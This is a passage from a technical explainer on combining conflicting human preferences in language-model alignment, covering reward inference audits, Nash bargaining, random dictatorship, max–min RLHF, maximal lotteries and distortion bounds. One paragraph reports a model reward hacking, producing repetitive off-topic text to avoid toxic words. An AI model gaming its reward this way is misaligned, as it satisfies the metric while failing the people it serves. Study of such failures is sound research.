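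Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and use each round's posterior as the prior for the next. They measure the posterior's volume by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix. For Llama-3.2-1B, the volume shrank in every round while accuracy rose. The log-determinant was −897 for the sequential method and −196 for a single fit. If both fits used the same data, exact Bayesian updating would have given the same posterior, so the gap would come from the approximation.

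A known weakness of the approximation is that it gives each weight its own variance and ignores correlations between weights. Suppose the two weights in the politeness example each have a prior variance of 1, and 100 pairs each measure their sum with a noise variance of 1. The true posterior standard deviation of each weight is 0.71, because the pairs don't measure the difference between the weights. The approximation gives 0.10. A shrinking volume is therefore weak evidence that the ambiguity is gone.

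The second test checks whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar text. Inserting irrelevant keywords into prompts raised the uncertainty. Across outputs, the variance of the inferred reward correlated at 0.989 with distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the model's form, since the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features move away from their average.

In the third and most convincing test, Bou and colleagues retrained the base model on the inferred reward and compared the result with training on the original classifier. The model hacked the first round's reward by writing repetitive, off-topic text that avoided toxic words. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier did. On a separate helpfulness dataset, the inferred reward scored the trained model's output higher in about 73% of pairs.

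Each of these audits involved a model trained on one reward. If a model were trained on several, even unlimited outputs and a perfect fit would not reveal the individual rewards. In the laptop example, a single reward that scores A and B 0.36 points above C produces exactly the same distribution at β = 1 as drawing a reward for each selection. An audit would return that single reward, which neither group holds.

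Changing the strength of selection would distinguish the single reward from drawing between the two original rewards. At β = 0.5, the single reward gives C a share of 0.20, while drawing between the two gives it 0.12. To run that comparison, an auditor would need access to the training procedure or to models the developer had already trained at both strengths.

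## Judging the result as a compromise between preferences

In the slow laptop example, repeated selection with a randomly drawn reward ends with half short answers (A), half long ones (B) and almost no medium-length ones (C). Falahati and colleagues interpret this kind of outcome as a fair compromise because it solves a bargaining problem from economics. Their proof is correct, but it leaves C out of the comparison.

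### The Nash bargaining result

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the outcome with the largest product of gains. A gain is what someone gets from a deal minus what they would get without one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the products are 4 and 3, so Nash's rule favours the answer worth the same to everyone. A weighted version raises each gain to a power that reflects bargaining strength.

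Falahati and colleagues apply the weighted version to two fixed distributions, P₁ over outputs in the first basin and P₂ over outputs in the second. The mixture p_α draws from P₁ with probability α and from P₂ otherwise. Group i's utility uᵢ is its average reward. Without a deal, each group gets what the other group's basin would give it, so d₁ = u₁(P₂) and d₂ = u₂(P₁). The theorem says that if each group prefers its own basin, the weighted Nash product

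(u₁(p_α) − d₁)^q · (u₂(p_α) − d₂)^(1−q)

is largest at α = q.

Let G₁ = u₁(P₁) − u₁(P₂) and G₂ = u₂(P₂) − u₂(P₁). An average over a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, so the gains are αG₁ and (1 − α)G₂. Their weighted product is G₁^q · G₂^(1−q) · α^q · (1 − α)^(1−q), and only the last two factors depend on α. The logarithm of those two factors, q log α + (1 − q) log(1 − α), has slope q/α − (1 − q)/(1 − α). This slope falls steadily as α rises and is zero only at α = q, so the product is largest there.

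The sizes of the gains don't affect where the maximum is. If the first group had 300 points at stake and the second had 3, the maximum would still be at q. Nash wanted this property because one person's points are hard to compare with another's. But the maximum is at q because the formula uses q as an exponent, and if a developer set q to 0.9 by mistake, the maximum would be at 0.9. The theorem therefore can't show that q was a fair choice.

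The result also depends on what each group gets if they reach no agreement. In the laptop example, these values, d₁ and d₂, are both 0. If the groups could keep the base model instead, which gives the three answers equally often, each would get 1.67. An even mix of A and B gives each only 1.5, so both groups would reject it.

### Letting the compromise compete

With C available, equal weights and no-deal values of 0, the best outcome is to choose C every time, which gives each group 2. When q = 0.9, the weighted Nash solution over all three answers is 70% A and 30% C, which gives the first group 2.7 and the second group 0.6. If only A and B are considered, the solution is 90% A and 10% B. The first group still gets 2.7, but the second group gets only 0.3.

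Repeated selection from large pools does maximise a Nash product over all outputs, including compromises, but with different utilities. Each utility is Zᵢ, the average of exp(rᵢ) over the model's outputs, and the product is Z₁^q · Z₂^(1−q). Falahati and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from their update formula, which has the same form as the expectation–maximisation step for estimating the shares in a mixture, with each output as a component and exp(rᵢ) as its likelihood. No round can therefore lower the product, and repeated rounds approach its maximum.

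This is the weighted Nash product for groups that value an answer at exp(reward) and get nothing without a deal. C is then worth e² ≈ 7.4 to each group, while an even chance of A or B is worth (e³ + 1)/2 ≈ 10.5. The even mix is therefore a good bargain for people who would rather toss a coin for 3 points or 0 than take a certain 2. If people instead value an answer in proportion to its reward, both groups would be better off with C.

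### Random dictatorship

Voting theorists have long studied a similar procedure called random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite option. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyse it for AI systems that choose between pairs of options, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

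Random dictatorship is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. A voter's choice matters only if they are drawn, and then they do best by naming their true favourite. The rule is also unanimous, meaning that if everyone has the same preferences, it picks what they all like best. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorships are the only voting rules with both properties when people can have any preferences over three or more outcomes. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that a developer doesn't need a separate model for each person. A single model with random outputs can give each person the same expected welfare as a random draw among separate models, either exactly or to any desired accuracy.

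Curation with a drawn reward only partly has these merits, because a Bradley–Terry choice depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If the first laptop group exaggerates by doubling all its scores, its true average reward after one round with a large pool rises from 1.63 to 1.75. Always keeping the drawn reward's top candidate would remove the incentive to exaggerate but would also make C rarer.

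The drawback of random dictatorship is that it ignores second choices. Suppose ten equal groups each have a different favourite answer, which they value at 3 and the other groups value at 0. All ten groups also value one further answer at 2.9. Random dictatorship never picks this shared answer, so each group gets an average of 0.3.

Random dictatorship also ignores how much people care. If 90% of people gain 0.1 from one option and 10% gain 10 from the other, random dictatorship produces an average value of 0.18, while always choosing the minority's option would produce 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss between the options and prove that, on this scale, the loss has no upper limit. The loss was limited on four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because they didn't combine majorities with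 weak preferences and minorities with strong ones.

### Averages, worst-off groups and lotteries

Other rules treat the same disagreement differently. The table shows the average rewards of the first and second groups under six of these rules, applied to A, B and C without a KL penalty.

| Rule | Outputs, equal groups | Values | Outputs, 90% in first group | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | Half A, half B | 1.5, 1.5 | 90% A, 10% B | 2.7, 0.3 |
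| Weighted Nash product | C | 2, 2 | 70% A, 30% C | 2.7, 0.6 |
| Highest average | C | 2, 2 | A | 3, 0 |
| Best for the worst-off group | C | 2, 2 | C | 2, 2 |
| Maximal lottery | C | 2, 2 | A | 3, 0 |
| Each user's group is known | A or B, by group | 3, 3 | A or B, by group | 3, 3 |

When the groups are the same size, only random dictatorship gives both groups less than C would. The other rules that give everyone the same distribution differ from each other only when one group is larger.

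In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues try to help the worst-off group of users. They sort users into clusters with a version of expectation–maximisation and train a reward model for each cluster. Each training step then finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the language model on that group's reward, with a KL penalty. This differs from scoring each answer by its lowest reward. If answer A scores 3 with one group and 0 with the other, and answer B scores the reverse, an even mix of the two has a worst-group average of 1.5, even though each answer's lowest reward is 0.

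According to *MPO* (2025), which describes a method for combining models trained on different preferences, the max–min objective amounts to a weighted sum of the rewards with the least favourable weights. In the laptop example those weights are equal, so at β = 1 the best max–min model gives C 45% of the time, as equal averaging does. The max–min model still gives C 45% of the time when the second group shrinks to 10% of users, whereas averaging with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 63% A, 6% B and 31% C.

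Tests with users simulated by GPT-4 showed the need for such a rule. When two groups with opposing tastes were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. At a ratio of ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, an open chat model, on three pairs of opposing tastes. GPT-4 judged the max–min model better than the starting model in 54.5% to 60% of comparisons for every group. Models trained on a ten-to-one mix won only 45% to 46% of comparisons for the minority.

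However, the max–min method learned from equal numbers of users in each group. The fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal groups. Against that model, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 8 points, and five of the six were below 3. The test used only 50 prompts, so gains that small are weak evidence.

Max–min training also needs scores that are comparable between groups. Adding 2 points to every r₁ score doesn't change any comparison within the first group, but it makes that group look better off. The max–min solution without a KL penalty then moves from C alone to two-thirds B and one-third C. A developer would therefore have to set each group's zero point by some convention, such as scoring a shared reference answer as zero.

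A maximal lottery is based on votes between pairs of answers instead of reward scores. It is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats, meaning that if one answer is drawn from it and one from any other distribution, on average at least as many people prefer the first as the second. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks it. If majorities form a cycle, the lottery mixes answers. For example, if a third of people rank three answers X > Y > Z, a third Y > Z > X, and a third Z > X > Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one, and the lottery picks each answer a third of the time.

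Despite its name, a maximal lottery doesn't divide the outputs in proportion to group size. With Bradley–Terry votes and equal laptop groups, C beats both A and B with 57% of the vote, so the lottery always outputs C. If people always voted for the answer they liked more and 51% preferred A, the lottery would always output A, while random dictatorship would output the other group's preferred answer 49% of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends the rule because it is the only one of its kind that satisfies the main conditions of Arrow's theorem, a result on the limits of voting, when those conditions are adapted to random choice. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards the same target by having it compete against versions of itself.

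### What pairwise votes leave out

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose because it learns from comparisons. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and people choose between answers by a Bradley–Terry rule that multiplies the utility gap by a number η. A larger η makes choices more consistent.

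If each person judges only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

Rescaling the laptop rewards to run from 0 to 1 makes η = 3, which gives a limit of 1.66. At η = 10, the limit is 5.0.

The proof uses an example with one valuable answer among many ordinary ones. Suppose η = 3 and 14.1% of people value a special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Votes between any two answers split 50–50, so it is impossible to tell from them which answer is special. Yet the special answer's average utility is 0.141, which is 1.64 times the 0.086 for any other answer. This ratio approaches 1.66 as the majority's preference gets weaker and the minority shrinks to keep the votes evenly split.

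Nash learning achieves this limit exactly, with or without a restriction on the KL distance from the base model. Ordinary RLHF does worse. Without the restriction, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or 2.75 at η = 3, and for large η it can be about twice the limit. With the restriction, its distortion can grow exponentially in η, because the reward model fits the most frequent comparisons best, and these may involve answers that the language model can hardly ever give while staying close to the base model. The reward model may then misrank the answers that the language model can give.

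These are worst cases. In the laptop example, both methods favour C, which has the highest average, so neither loses anything without a KL penalty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a 2026 review, describes some links between voting rules and alignment as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, adding the time each person takes to choose brings the distortion down to 1 as data accumulates. Response time carries information about how strongly someone prefers an answer.

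Choosing answers based on the user's group can give better results than any single distribution, as the last row of the laptop table shows. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this to overlapping groups. A user may be both a beginner and a programmer, for example, but can get only one answer. The paper's algorithm needs one comparison per user and achieves the distortion limit for every group at once, relative to the best single distribution for that group. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

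### Coverage, equal influence and the starting model

A further result in *The Alignment Game* concerns the fairness properties that its loop of owner and public selection can have at the same time. Falahati and colleagues state that if the two sides have different sets of favourite outputs, the loop can't have all three of these properties:

- **Full coverage.** Outputs that only the owner likes best and outputs that only the public likes best both keep a positive share in the long run.
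- **Symmetric influence.** Swapping the two reward functions leaves the final distribution unchanged.
- **Independence of the starting model.** Any two starting models that can produce every output lead to the same final distribution.

The laptop rewards show how these properties conflict. If both sides' selections feed into the next round and pools are large, C takes over because it has the highest total reward, so coverage fails. Without C, A and B have equal totals and both survive, but only in the proportions the starting model gave them.

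A different procedure, drawing one reward per selection, can have all three properties. With large pools and q = 0.5, any starting model that sometimes gives A, B and C ends up giving A half the time and B half the time, and swapping the rewards doesn't change this. The theorem therefore doesn't extend to every kind of repeated Bradley–Terry curation, although the paper's abstract states it that broadly.

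In more realistic cases, the result of the random draw usually depends on the starting model. For example, a model that initially words the short answer politely three times as often as bluntly will keep that ratio if both versions score the same. If the developer chooses unequal sampling weights, influence is no longer symmetric either. Coverage can also fail when a good enough compromise displaces the other answers, or when a minority's share of selections is too small for the pool size.

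### When variety helps and when every answer counts

How well an even mix of A and B serves users depends partly on how many answers they see. A user who gets one answer has a 50% chance of getting their favourite and an average reward of 1.5, less than the 2 from C. With two independent answers to choose from, the chance of seeing the favourite is 75%, and the better answer has an average reward of 2.25. With four, as on Midjourney, the chance is 94% and the average reward is 2.81. Variety therefore suits tasks where people can pick from several outputs or easily ask again, such as brainstorming and image generation, much more than it suits a single reply to an urgent question.

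Safety rules are different because one bad answer can do harm that good answers don't undo. Suppose r₁ scores helpfulness and r₂ scores safety. Then A is a useful but dangerous answer, B is a safe refusal, and C is a helpful answer with the dangerous details left out. An even mix of A and B has a respectable average safety score of 1.5, but half its answers are dangerous.

Guarantees about averages don't solve this problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while keeping each person's expected welfare above a chosen floor. On preferences from 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, the floor protected those whom the other rules left worse off than a random choice would, though it lowered average welfare somewhat. But a floor of 1.5 on expected safety would still allow the even mix of A and B, and so would a max–min rule with the same target.

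If every answer must be safe, a developer can discard unsafe candidates before drawing a reward. Only B and C would then compete, and the draw could decide matters on which people may reasonably differ, such as length or tone. The filter is only as accurate as the safety scorer, and the retrained model may still produce unsafe answers. If 1% of a model's answers to a request are dangerous, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The developer therefore also needs to check answers before users see them.
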